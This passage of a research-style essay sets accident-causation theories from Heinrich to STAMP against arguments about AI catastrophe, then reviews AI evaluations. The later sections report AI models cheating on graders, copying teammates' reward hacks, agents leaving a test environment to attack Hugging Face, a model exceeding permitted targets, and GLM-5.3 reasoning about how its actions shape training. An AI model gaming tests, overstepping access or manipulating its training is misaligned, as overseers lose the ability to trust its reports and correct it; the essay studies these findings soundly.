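| 3 | 21 | 7 |
| 4 or more | 5 | 1 |

The last column comes from the Poisson distribution. If everyone has the same average number of accidents, λ (here about 0.47), the probability that a person has k accidents is λᵏe^(−λ)/k!. Greenwood and the statistician Udny Yule got a much better fit by assuming that each woman had her own steady accident rate. Later researchers called this rate accident proneness and hoped to measure it so that employers could keep the most accident-prone people away from dangerous work.

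Chance alone gives a few people most of the accidents, so they can easily look accident-prone when they aren't. Suppose 20 accidents fall at random on 100 workers who are all equally careful. On average, 82 workers will have none, 16 will have one and 2 will have two or more. Dismissing the 18 who had accidents would remove nobody more dangerous than the rest. If they stayed, about 3 of them would have an accident the following year, the same rate as everyone else.

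Newspapers and officials made this mistake for decades, pointing to the small share of drivers who had most of the crashes. The shorter the period counted, the smaller the group that seems to be to blame. According to a 1956 reply that Haight quotes, at most 200,000 of Britain's six million drivers were in accidents that injured someone in 1952, so about 3% of drivers had all of that year's injury accidents. In an average hour of that year, about 25 drivers had all of that hour's injury accidents.

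Chance alone does not explain the munitions figures. The 68 women with two or more accidents were 11% of the workforce and had 56% of the accidents. By chance, about 8% of the women would have had two or more accidents, and together they would have had about 37% of the total. Newbold (1927), in *Practical Applications of the Statistics of Repeated Events, Particularly to Industrial Accidents*, reports that the same women's accidents in two consecutive three-month periods correlated at 0.4 to 0.7. But a woman who works at a more dangerous machine will also have more accidents, month after month. Newbold, whose own larger study covered 16,188 accidents to nearly 9,000 workers, warned that perfectly uniform conditions are very hard to find in a factory.

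Even if all the difference lay in the women themselves, replacing those 68 with average workers would have cut accidents by much less than 56%. On Greenwood and Yule's model, accidents over the next five weeks would have fallen by only about 15%, because much of the 68 women's bad record was bad luck.

Researchers then spent some thirty years looking for a test that would predict who was accident-prone. They tried reaction times, coordination, steadiness and much else, but no test correlated strongly with people's accidents. Meanwhile the idea became popular. A report to the US House of Representatives in 1938 described a small group of drivers who were "definitely accident prone", which suggested that the authorities had a simple remedy in taking away their licences. After the war, a review of more than two hundred studies found that the statistics in almost all of them were invalid or irrelevant.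 A. M. Adelstein followed railway shunters in South Africa and found that the men with the most accidents in their first year did not differ significantly from the rest over the next three years.

The hypothesis that some people are accident-prone had some support. Adelstein found some sign of proneness among the men he could follow for eleven years, though he thought it probably mattered little compared with chance. *What Influences the Association between Previous and Future Crashes among Cyclists?* cites a meta-analysis that found more people with repeated injuries than chance would produce, with a pooled odds ratio of 1.40. Haight guesses that proneness exists but that nobody can measure it. The hypothesis failed mainly as a basis for prevention, and engineers who made cars and machines safer for everybody no longer needed to know who was accident-prone.

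### Heinrich's dominoes

Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance engineer, published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He had classified 75,000 accidents, 12,000 from closed insurance claims and 63,000 from plant owners' records. He attributed 88% to unsafe acts by people and 10% to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and judged the other 2% unpreventable. A picture of five falling dominoes, which TU Delft's *History of Safety Science* dates to 1941, made his theory famous. The dominoes stood for a person's ancestry and social environment, a personal fault, an unsafe act or physical hazard, the accident, and the injury. Removing the third domino would keep the last two from falling.

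Heinrich had far more data than most people who theorise about disasters, but his 88% figure is weak evidence about what causes accidents, because he assigned each accident only one cause. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, quotes his rule that "in no case were both personal and mechanical causes charged". A study of 91,773 injuries in Pennsylvania in 1953 didn't impose this rule, and it reported unsafe acts in 93% of the nonfatal cases and hazardous conditions in 92%. If each nonfatal injury had at least one of the two causes, then 85% had both, and a clerk applying Heinrich's rule could have attributed anything from 8% to 93% of these injuries to unsafe acts.

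The source material was also poor. Insurance claims rarely recorded causes, and later editors of Heinrich's book could not find his research files. Manuele prefers the management theorist W. Edwards Deming's rule that 85% of problems lie in the system and 15% with the worker, and says he reached a similar conclusion after reading more than 1,700 incident reports. But he also says that about 80% of those reports had inadequate information about causes, so the reversed ratio has much the same weakness as Heinrich's.

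Heinrich's second claim matters more for judging threat models. He estimated that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. He also thought that the three kinds mostly have the same causes, so many safety managers concluded that preventing small accidents would prevent large ones in proportion. American workers' compensation claims from 1999 to 2003 don't fit this conclusion. Claims worth less than $2,000 fell about three times as much as claims worth $10,000 to $50,000, and about five times as much as those above $50,000. Manuele's explanation is that many serious injuries come from unusual combinations of events that rarely appear in minor accidents.

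Some of the criticism of Heinrich is unfair. *Heinrich's Local Rationality* (Busch 2019) found that recent safety writers often attribute views to him that his work doesn't support, partly because a new movement needed a villain. Heinrich also knew that real accidents do not run like dominoes. *Leveson and Dekker on Reason* (Hopkins 2023) points out that he wrote that a person with faults may not act unsafely, and that an unsafe act may not cause an accident. Investigators displaced his theory by asking why the unsafe act had happened, rather than through any single discovery. The answers led them to badly designed equipment, missing maintenance and decisions by managers.

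### Energy and barriers

Physicians instead borrowed from epidemiology. Epidemiologists had controlled cholera by studying the victim, the agent of disease and the environment together, and in 1949 John Gordon proposed studying injuries the same way. William Haddon, an American physician, popularized the idea that the agent of injury is energy. Falls, burns, electric shocks and car crashes all hurt people by transferring more energy than the body can take. Prevention then means removing the energy, putting a barrier in its path or protecting the person it would reach.

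This theory is as unified as any in the history of accident research, and it did the most practical good. A seat belt works the same way whether the driver was drunk, tired or unlucky. Haight calls the changes to vehicles and roads from the 1960s to the 1980s overwhelmingly successful. In 2015 Charles Kahane of the US road safety agency estimated that vehicle safety technologies had saved more than 600,000 lives in the United States since 1960, with seat belts accounting for over half.

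Energy is a single mechanism only at the last stage, where the harm occurs. Many different errors can lead to a crash, but crashes injure people in only a few physical ways, so Haddon didn't need to know which error would come next. The theory does little to help an investigator explain why a barrier was missing, and a series of industrial disasters in the 1970s and 1980s made that question urgent.

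### Normal accidents

In March 1979, the pumps feeding water to the steam generators stopped at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. A relief valve opened, as it should have, but then failed to close. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the signal to close, so the operators thought the valve was shut. They cut back the emergency cooling because their instruments appeared to show too much water in the reactor, and part of the core melted.

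The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that design cannot eliminate disasters in systems that have many hidden interactions and are tightly coupled. The hidden interactions keep operators from understanding what is happening, and the tight coupling lets one failure spread before anyone can intervene. Small faults will therefore occasionally combine into a disaster. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

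Perrow's evidence was case studies of nuclear plants, chemical works, aircraft, ships, dams and other technologies. He had no way to measure a plant's complexity or coupling before it had an accident, and he conceded that most accidents have simpler causes, such as the failure of a single part. Researchers at Berkeley then studied organisations that looked accident-prone on his theory but had very good records, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They attributed these records to training, spare capacity and a willingness to let junior staff stop an operation. The two sides never settled the dispute, because a good record might mean that an organisation had learned to prevent such accidents or that it hadn't had one yet.

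### The Swiss cheese model

James Reason, a British psychologist, became interested in error in the early 1970s after he absent-mindedly spooned cat food into a teapot. He collected everyday slips from himself, his wife and his students, and later studied official reports on Chernobyl, Challenger and other disasters. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how his best-known model, the Swiss cheese model, grew out of this work. In 1987, the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes on a napkin to represent an organisation's defences, and Reason added holes to them. A medical journal first showed the planes as slices of cheese in 2000.

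In the Swiss cheese model of accidents, each slice is a safeguard and each hole a weakness in it. Some holes come from mistakes or violations by people on the spot. Others are latent conditions, such as poor design or too few maintenance staff, which may go unnoticed for years. An accident happens when holes in every slice line up. For example, Engineering X's *Bexley train crash* describes a 1997 derailment in London in which an overloaded train was going too fast on badly maintained track. Other trains had passed safely over the same track without combining all three faults, though some of them had probably been overloaded or speeding.

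Some critics of Reason's Swiss cheese model think it is wrong, and others think it is vague. The engineer Nancy Leveson calls it Heinrich's dominoes with different terminology. Hopkins replies that this confuses two kinds of cause. The fall of the first domino is sufficient to bring down the rest, whereas a hole in one slice is only necessary for an accident, because the next slice will normally stop it. Hopkins is right about the logic, and also that Reason traced operators' errors back to the organisation instead of blaming the operators. Leveson's better point is that separate slices suggest independent risks of failure. Hopkins concedes in a footnote that real barriers often depend on one another, though he doesn't consider this the model's fault.

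The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. When Thomas Perneger tested health professionals who were comfortable with the model, only half of them correctly interpreted the arrow through the holes as the path to an accident, and 30% identified an active error as one of the holes. Reason acknowledged that no crucial experiment could refute the model, and said he had never meant it to be scientific in that sense. Larouzee and Le Coze defend it mainly as useful, because engineers, managers and regulators can all discuss the same picture. They also suggest that some of the criticism is commercially motivated, because Reason's model had created a consulting market in which his critics sell alternatives. They may be right about the motive, but Reason sold consulting too, and a commercial motive isn't evidence of who is right about the model.

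### Safety as a matter of control

The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen thought a list of failed defences left out the forces that wear them down. In work he drew together in 1997, he described people at every level of an organisation adjusting their work to save money and effort. Each adjustment is sensible and usually does no harm, but together they move the organisation towards the limit of what is safe, and nobody can see their full combined effect. His method, the AcciMap, charts an accident's causes on levels that run from the government and the regulator down to the equipment.

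Leveson's theory, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats safety as a control problem. A safety constraint is a condition that must hold, such as "no two aircraft may come within a set distance of each other". Somebody or something has to enforce it by giving instructions, receiving feedback and keeping an accurate picture of the system. An accident happens when this control is inadequate, which can occur even if every component works as designed.

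Erik Hollnagel's FRAM (Functional Resonance Analysis Method) starts from ordinary work instead of failure. People constantly adapt to shortages of time, staff and information, which is why work usually goes well. Occasionally several normal variations reinforce one another and produce an outcome out of proportion to any of them. An investigator using FRAM describes each activity, how it depends on the others and how much it varies from day to day.

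All three theories rest mostly on case studies and on ideas from control engineering and systems theory. The Swiss cheese model is still the most popular. Underwood (2013) wrote a thesis, *Examining the Systemic Accident Analysis Research-Practice Gap*, about the gap between what researchers recommend and what investigators use.

### One derailment seen through three models

On 23 February 2007, an express train from London to Glasgow derailed at 95 miles an hour near Grayrigg in Cumbria. One passenger died and more than eighty people were injured. The train had run over a set of points, the movable rails that guide trains from one track to another, and the bars that should have held these rails apart had come loose or broken. The official investigators found that a bolted joint had failed and that the points were wrongly set up, which put extra strain on the fastenings. Five days before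 the derailment, a supervisor who had agreed to inspect that stretch of line had left out the part with the points. An underlying factor was that Network Rail, which was responsible for the track, did not fully understand how such points behaved under load.

An investigator who followed Heinrich would look for the nearest cause that was easy to prevent, and would stop at the missed inspection. That finding is true and useful, since an inspection would probably have caught the fault. The remedy would be to discipline or retrain the supervisor. But the joint could still work loose, and the safety of an express train would still depend on one person remembering to complete the inspection walk.

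An investigator using the Swiss cheese model would find several holes: the joint, the set-up, the inspection and the company's poor understanding of its own equipment. The derailment could not have happened without all of them, so repairing any one would have helped. This is a much better list of things to fix, but it is less good at showing that the holes were connected. The wrong set-up strained the joint, and the company's poor understanding helps to explain why its staff neither prevented the strain nor recognised the danger.

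An investigator using STAMP would start with a constraint, that no train may cross points whose rails can move out of position, and then look at everyone who had to enforce it. No one, including the supervisor, had a reliable way to find out that the inspection was incomplete. Senior managers lacked the information to see how much risk the points carried. The remedy is better feedback, so that a missed inspection raises an alarm before the next train arrives. However, the analysis can grow almost without limit, because hardly any organisation has perfect control of anything, and the method doesn't rank the flaws by how much each contributed.

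In *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, Underwood and Waterson (2014) compared an Australian version of Reason's Swiss cheese model, AcciMap and STAMP by applying each to the Grayrigg train derailment. They concluded that all three took a systems approach, which undercuts the claim that Reason's model is obsolete. The Swiss cheese diagram and the AcciMap were more concise. STAMP followed systems theory more closely but took more work, so they thought it might suit researchers better than investigators with a deadline.

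Other comparisons also show that methods describe the same accident differently. Ladkin compared Hopkins's AcciMap of a 1999 rail accident at Glenbrook in Australia with a Why-Because Graph, a diagram that traces each event to the events it depended on. The AcciMap had 19 nodes, fewer than a Why-Because Graph usually has, and much of it covered the railway's culture, including its preoccupation with running on time. In both studies the analysts drew on other people's completed investigations, so the comparisons can show how well each method organises known facts, but not whether an investigator who started with that method would have found different facts.

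### What the field learned about many causes

Textbooks often present accident models as a progression from simple to complex. *Models of Causation* (Toft, Dell and colleagues, 2012), for example, goes from simple linear models to complex linear and then complex non-linear ones. Larouzee and Le Coze object to treating this order as a ranking. Their objection is reasonable because "many causes" can mean two different things.

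"Many causes" can mean that one accident needed several conditions at once, as at Grayrigg and Bexley. The Swiss cheese model describes accidents of this kind. The phrase can also mean that accidents happen by several different routes, as in a pluralist case. Accident researchers learned the first point thoroughly. It applies to both single-mechanism and pluralist arguments about AI, because anyone who predicts a catastrophe, whether from power-seeking or from a stolen model, has to explain why every safeguard along the way would fail. It is therefore no reason to prefer a pluralist argument to a single-mechanism one.

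The record is mixed on how many routes lead to accidents. Investigators gave up the idea that most accidents come from one kind of person or one kind of act. But their most influential theories were still attempts to find something that all accidents share. For Haddon it was energy, and for Perrow, in the worst accidents, it was complexity and tight coupling. Leveson goes furthest, since STAMP treats every accident, whether a derailment, a drug overdose in a hospital or the loss of a spacecraft, as a failure to enforce safety constraints.

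STAMP can easily bring different accidents under one explanation, however, because after any accident an analyst can always name a constraint that would have prevented it and observe that nobody enforced it. A good fit is therefore hardly evidence. STAMP is useful because it helps investigators ask good questions, but its success shouldn't lend credibility to a claim like instrumental convergence, which gives a particular reason why control would fail and could be wrong.

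### Better descriptions or fewer accidents

Nobody appears to have shown that organisations using the newer models have fewer accidents than similar organisations using the older ones. A direct test would assign companies at random to different methods of investigation and count their accidents over the following years. This might be possible for minor injuries, but major accidents are so rare in any one company that the test would need many companies or several decades.

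Researchers have mostly counted something easier to measure than prevention, such as how many contributing factors a method identifies. Finding more factors may improve prevention, or it may only produce longer reports whose recommendations nobody has the money to carry out. Reason himself wrote in 1997 that the search for remote causes might have gone too far. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Theory of Accident Causes* (2011) describes the theories it reviews as conceptual and "of limited use in preventing and controlling accidents".

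Britain's railways show how hard it is to attribute a safety improvement to a particular model. *Role of accident investigation at a time of improving railway safety* (International Railway Safety Council, 2018) lists four train accidents between October 2000 and November 2004 that killed 28 people in all. After Britain's independent rail investigator began work in October 2005, no main-line accident killed more than one person until three people died at Carmont in Scotland in 2020. At the earlier rate of about one such accident a year, a gap that long would be extremely unlikely to occur by chance. But in the same years the railway had also fitted equipment that stops trains passing red signals and had withdrawn its weakest carriages. At Grayrigg, most of the train went down an embankment, but the modern carriages largely kept their shape, which is Haddon's kind of protection and worked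 even though no one had foreseen the loose bolts.

The strongest evidence of prevention therefore supports an old and simple theory about the last step before harm. Road safety researchers can compare belted and unbelted people in thousands of similar crashes, while no one can run a comparable test of feedback between a board of directors and a track inspector. Applying the newer theories may prevent many accidents, but the evidence so far shows only that they describe accidents more fully.

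### A case where one cause was enough

Medicine moved in the opposite direction with cholera, from many causes to one. In the mid-nineteenth century, doctors blamed it on bad air, damp ground, poverty, diet and weak constitutions, often in combination. Max von Pettenkofer, Germany's leading hygienist, had a sophisticated theory of this type, in which a germ played a part but had to ripen in suitable soil before it could cause an epidemic. Robert Koch identified the bacterium in 1884 and argued that it spread directly, mainly through drinking water.

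In 1892 cholera killed more than 8,000 people in Hamburg. Neighbouring Altona had the same weather and similar soil, and took its water from the same river, downstream of Hamburg's sewage. But unlike Hamburg, Altona filtered its water, and the epidemic largely stopped at the boundary between them. That autumn Pettenkofer drank a culture of the bacteria to prove that they were harmless without the right local conditions, and had only mild diarrhoea.

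Pettenkofer's experiment showed that the germ was not sufficient, as he had always said. Poverty, crowding and a person's general health also affect who falls ill and who dies. But the germ's necessity mattered more, because a city that kept the bacteria out of its water could prevent epidemics even while its soil stayed damp and its people stayed poor. A long list of real contributing factors had drawn attention away from the one factor that every case required.

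The success of germ theory also misled some doctors, who expected other diseases to be caused by germs too. When doctors in the Dutch East Indies investigated beriberi, a disease that damages the nerves and heart, they looked for a bacterium. In the 1890s, Christiaan Eijkman noticed that chickens fed on polished rice developed a similar disease, and later researchers traced beriberi to the lack of a vitamin that polishing removes.

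Koch could look for the cholera germ in a water supply before anyone had caught the disease from it. Heinrich's unsafe act could not be identified in this way, because an investigator looking back on an accident can nearly always find an act to call unsafe. Accident proneness had the same problem, because people could recognise it only from someone's record of past accidents. A single-mechanism argument about AI is much stronger if its proponents can say how to detect the mechanism in a system that hasn't yet done any harm.

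To be comparable to the cholera germ, instrumental convergence would also have to be necessary for every AI catastrophe. It isn't if a gradual handover of decisions or a terrorist with an obedient system could cause one too. At most, it would be the cause of one kind of catastrophe among several, just as cholera, malaria and tuberculosis each have their own microbe. A safeguard against one kind may therefore not prevent the others, just as filtering water helps prevent cholera but not malaria, which mosquitoes spread.

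### Thousands of accidents and no AI catastrophes

All these comparisons depend on having cases to study. Adelstein had 1,452 accidents to analyse, so he could show that the men who had the most accidents in one year were not the ones to dismiss. Koch could compare two cities, one of which filtered its water. AI has caused no existential catastrophe, so nobody can say what share of such catastrophes starts with a misaligned system, or check whether a proposed cause was present each time. Heinrich had 75,000 cases, yet his method of sorting them misled safety managers for decades. People who argue about AI catastrophes sort imagined cases, so their choice of categories can determine the result even more easily.

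Smaller AI incidents are plentiful and are the obvious substitute, but the compensation figures are a reason to use them with care. If minor and serious injuries in the same workplaces can have different causes, a record of chatbots giving bad advice may provide little evidence of how a civilisation could lose control of its future. Incidents are more informative when they involve the same process that would operate in a catastrophe, as they may when a system tries to avoid shutdown in a test.

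Most accident models also assume that a hazard, such as a loose bolt, doesn't adapt to the people trying to control it, so a barrier that has worked a thousand times will probably work again. A terrorist looks for gaps in the safeguards, and a misaligned system might too. Several safeguards could then fail together, and a good record under ordinary conditions would be weak evidence of protection. This matters less when decisions are handed over gradually, because no one needs to be looking for gaps, and Rasmussen's account of small, sensible adjustments may fit quite well.

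Hopkins argues that preventing accidents doesn't require predicting the future, because investigators can learn from each accident how to prevent others like it. After the Grayrigg derailment, Network Rail checked about 700 similar sets of points. A developer can do something similar after a minor incident with an AI system, or after a serious one that people survive and understand. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody able to make such a check, so the safeguards against it have to work without lessons from a previous case.

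## Checking the mechanisms against tests of AI systems

Researchers can give an AI system the same task hundreds of times and record how it fails. These tests provide evidence about an early step in the arguments about catastrophe, because a single mechanism and several separate causes should produce different patterns of failure in current AI systems.

### What each view predicts

If instrumental convergence already drives behaviour, capable systems should behave in similar ways in unrelated jobs. An agent that books travel and an agent that repairs software should both take access they don't need and resist attempts to stop or change them, and both should do this more as they get better at planning. If failures have separate causes, they should vary more between systems. One model might flatter its users and another might delete their files, and a change in training that stopped the flattery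 would not reduce the deletions.

Gaming the grader is a rival single mechanism. In reinforcement learning, a grader scores a system's attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well, but graders make mistakes. If a fake solution earns the same score as a real one and takes less work, training will strengthen the habit of faking. This would happen in any system that learns this way, whatever its goals, so the process is general enough to serve as a mechanism in arguments about AI. It would lead to cheating wherever the checks are weak, but not to a general drive to acquire resources or survive.

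Defenders of instrumental convergence who accept Carlsmith's analysis expect open power-seeking only from systems with a good chance of succeeding. The absence of such behaviour in today's models is therefore weak evidence against the theory. Finding it across many unrelated tasks would be much stronger evidence for the theory.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether very capable AI will fail by systematically pursuing the wrong goal or by taking nonsensical actions that further no goal. To put a number on this, they ran each model many times on the same question. Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The two add up to the total error:

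Error = Bias² + Variance.

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = (variance, summed over all questions) / (error, summed over all questions).

A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and a score of 1 means all its error comes from inconsistency. Statisticians usually measure bias and variance by training a model repeatedly, but Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and varied only the randomness in its answers and the worked examples in some of the prompts.

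Suppose three coding agents each repair a program many times, and two automatic tests check every repair. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. The error is the squared distance from a perfect score, averaged over the two tests.

| Agent | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes the first test and always fails the second | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0% |
| Fails each test in half of its runs | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 50% |
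| Fails each test in one run in ten | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 90% |

The first two agents fail equally often, but only the first has a consistent fault. The third fails much less often than either and has by far the highest error-incoherence. If an agent fails a test with probability p, its error is p, its bias² is p² and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence on that test is 1 − p, the same as its pass rate.

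### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The tasks included answering multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repairing real software, and answering questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. The team usually took at least 30 samples per question.

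In every setting, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason for longer on harder questions, so difficulty could have explained this. To control for it, the researchers split the answers to each science question at the median length, and the attempts at each software repair at the median number of actions. The longer half was still markedly more incoherent, though about as accurate. On one question about disconnection, Sonnet 4 gave a different response in nearly every sample.

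The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors on all the general-knowledge questions. Their remaining errors were more consistent on easy questions but less consistent, or about the same, on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. One possible reason for the pattern on easy questions is that some official answers in such tests are wrong, and a strong model will disagree with those every time.

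The researchers also trained small models of different sizes to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as learning the right objective faster than learning to stick to it over many steps. But the models copied a program that always pursued a single known objective, so the experiment can't show which objective a system would learn from ordinary training.

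Averaging several answers reduced the variance in proportion to their number, but an agent acting in the world often can't reset and try again. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget also helped slightly, except with Sonnet 4.

Hägele and colleagues infer from this evidence that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks will probably be inconsistent. They expect AI sometimes to cause what they call industrial accidents, through unpredictable misbehaviour, and think the consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal is less likely. Such accidents could still kill people, but they would call for different precautions than the pursuit of a misaligned goal would.

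### Whether scatter on bounded tasks bears on long-term goals

Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a known right answer and an average to compare with it, which excludes most open-ended goals. They also didn't investigate why incoherence rises. A larger problem is that neither bias nor variance corresponds neatly to having a goal. A model that always gives the same wrong boiling point for a chemical shows pure bias but has no hidden purpose. A burglar who tries a different door every night has a steady purpose, even though his choice of doors would look random.

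Rare failures are a particular problem for the measure. If a system resists shutdown in one run out of ten, its error is 90% incoherent by the arithmetic above, but a takeover would have to succeed only once. The measure is also a share of the error, so it can rise while the amount of erratic behaviour falls. In the table, the agent with 90% error-incoherence has less than half the variance of the agent with 50%.

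Scatter could protect people from long secret plans. If a plan takes 50 steps and the system has a 5% chance of going off course at each, it will finish only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰). A system that notices and corrects its own drift doesn't have this weakness, and developers are working hard to build such systems because customers want long jobs finished. The protection therefore depends on whether self-correction learned on ordinary work would also serve a goal that nobody intended. Measurements on multiple-choice questions can't settle that, and the models in this study are much weaker than those available at the end of 2026.

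The study also barely tests the rival mechanism. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts, the model's departure from its training objective and the objective's departure from what the developers wanted. They believe the second part was not a serious problem in their tasks, which had right answers. Where the objective is badly specified, they worry that this part would come to dominate as models improve, because a more capable model is expected to pursue a faulty objective more reliably. Although their study is about randomness, they therefore recommend more research on cheating and misspecified goals.

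### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Experiments in 2025 found direct evidence that different kinds of misbehaviour can share a cause. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant supplying code with security holes without warning the user. The training data contained nothing about humans, power or morality. Afterwards, in conversations unrelated to code, the model sometimes said that AI should enslave humanity or gave dangerous advice. It did so in about 20% of its answers to a set of selected questions, while the original model almost never did.

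When the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a security class, training on the same code did not cause the broad change. The change must therefore have depended on what supplying the code implied about the assistant's character. Unlike instrumental convergence, Amodei's account of models as collections of humanlike personas gives a reason to expect this difference.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI then examined the internal activity of such models and found a pattern that they associated with a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made a normal model misbehave, and weakening it made a misaligned model behave better. Training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour undid most of the damage. This comes closer to identifying a detectable cause than anything in the argument from reward functions, because researchers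 can look for the pattern before the model has done any harm.

In the Anthropic experiment in which Claude cheated and then became destructive in other ways, the other bad behaviours increased sharply at about the point in training when the model learned to cheat. This is hard to explain if each behaviour had its own source. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, mentions further Anthropic research from August 2026 with a similar result.

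In Myrvold's terms, these experiments made apparently unrelated behaviours informative about one another. They also show that inconsistent failures are no evidence of separate causes. If GPT-4o's 20% rate had been the same on every question, and each answer counted as a pass or a failure, its misbehaviour would have scored 80% on error-incoherence, even though the researchers had caused all of it with one set of training data.

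### Gaming the grading as a single mechanism

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Forbes Australia reported that he worries training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading.

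There is plenty of evidence for the first part of this. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all its capability tests. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in one set of cybersecurity tests tried to get round the rules, and GPT-5.4 did so in about 14% of cases. Researchers at OpenAI describe a model that, after training to raise its capabilities, reasoned at length about what a test might be rewarding. It could guess wrongly. For example, a model may recognise a test of whether it refuses dangerous instructions but conclude that the test rewards following them.

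For cheating to lead to a takeover, the system would have to care about its scores, or something like them, beyond the task in hand, and then find that controlling the graders was the best way to secure them. The last steps of this argument rely on instrumental convergence. Christiano's older story, in which society optimises whatever it can measure until people can no longer steer it, doesn't, because systems that are good at producing favourable reports could bring about that outcome without wanting power.

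*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied how cheating spreads between agents in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. When agents were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before any teammate had submitted anything. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. The cheating carried over to new problems, at a rate of 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, compared with 32% among those that had seen an empty record.

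That looks like one disposition appearing in different tasks. But most agents also copied a cheat labelled "rejected", which would be strange if they were optimizing only for a passing score. Imitation explains this better. Nearly every agent copied when the label was "accepted", so approval also mattered, but the simplest form of gaming the grading can't explain all the copying.

Vaid's results also make Hägele and colleagues' finding that averaging removes scatter less reassuring. Averaging works that well only when the errors are independent, and errors that agents copy from their neighbours are not. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, against 2% of the others. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.5, averaging over 32 agents removes slightly less than half of the variance, instead of the 97% it would remove if the errors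 were independent.

### Cheating rates from 0.8% to 62.8%

The variation between models is the best evidence for separate causes. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, records how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, while Faisal reports rates of 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rates can also differ greatly between models from the same developer. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% and its successor, Opus 5.5, in 4.1%.

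A tendency that rose inevitably with capability wouldn't produce these figures, since GPT-6.2 Astra is among the most capable models on sale. The figures are less of a problem for the explanation that models learn to game their grading, because developers may differ in how well they close the loopholes in their graders.

Gray Swan's category also covers more than fooling a grader. In one of Faisal's examples, an agent whose job was to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is closer to carelessness or zeal. Models also rank differently on different hazards. Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's but were among the best at resisting hidden instructions planted in the material they read. This counts against a single scale running from well-behaved models to badly behaved ones, but it doesn't rule out a common disposition behind the cheating,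 since resisting such attacks is partly a skill.

Low rates should be treated with some caution. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a quick experiment, which it acknowledges is tentative. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs of one environment designed to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt mentioned that the environment measured behaviour. The same change made little difference for its predecessor, Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). If models increasingly recognise tests without being told, a falling rate could reflect better conduct or better recognition. Results also vary between tests. Gray Swan gives Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 the same rate, 4.1%, but on the benchmark that peralice used, Opus 5.5 cheated about three times as often as Fable 5.2.

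One result is in the direction that instrumental convergence predicts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests in which the model went beyond its permitted targets more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The extra access helped with the model's task, which was to complete a cybersecurity evaluation.

Real agents had done something similar in July 2026. According to Faisal, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test left their closed environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, while looking for ways to deceive the test's scorer. Defenders of instrumental convergence can fairly point out that the agents acquired access because it was useful for something else. The usefulness claim and a limited version of the pursuit claim both fit the case. But gaming the grading explains it at least as well, and agents that pursue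 a test score are still far from being agents that would disempower humanity.

### A model that considers its own training

The result closest to Bostrom's list concerns goal preservation. Axel Højmark and Ezra Newman of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, read transcripts from routine tests of GLM-5.3, a Chinese model. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the model occasionally reasoned that developers might train on its output, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. It sometimes took this into account when deciding what to do. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the tests didn't mention training.

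In these examples the model appeared to believe that it was protecting goals its developers shared. Højmark and Newman warn that a model could use the same reasoning to preserve bad goals, by behaving well during training so that training doesn't change them. An internal OpenAI model showed similar reasoning during its own training. In some cases it asked the developers to exclude an output from training or to give that output a negative reward.

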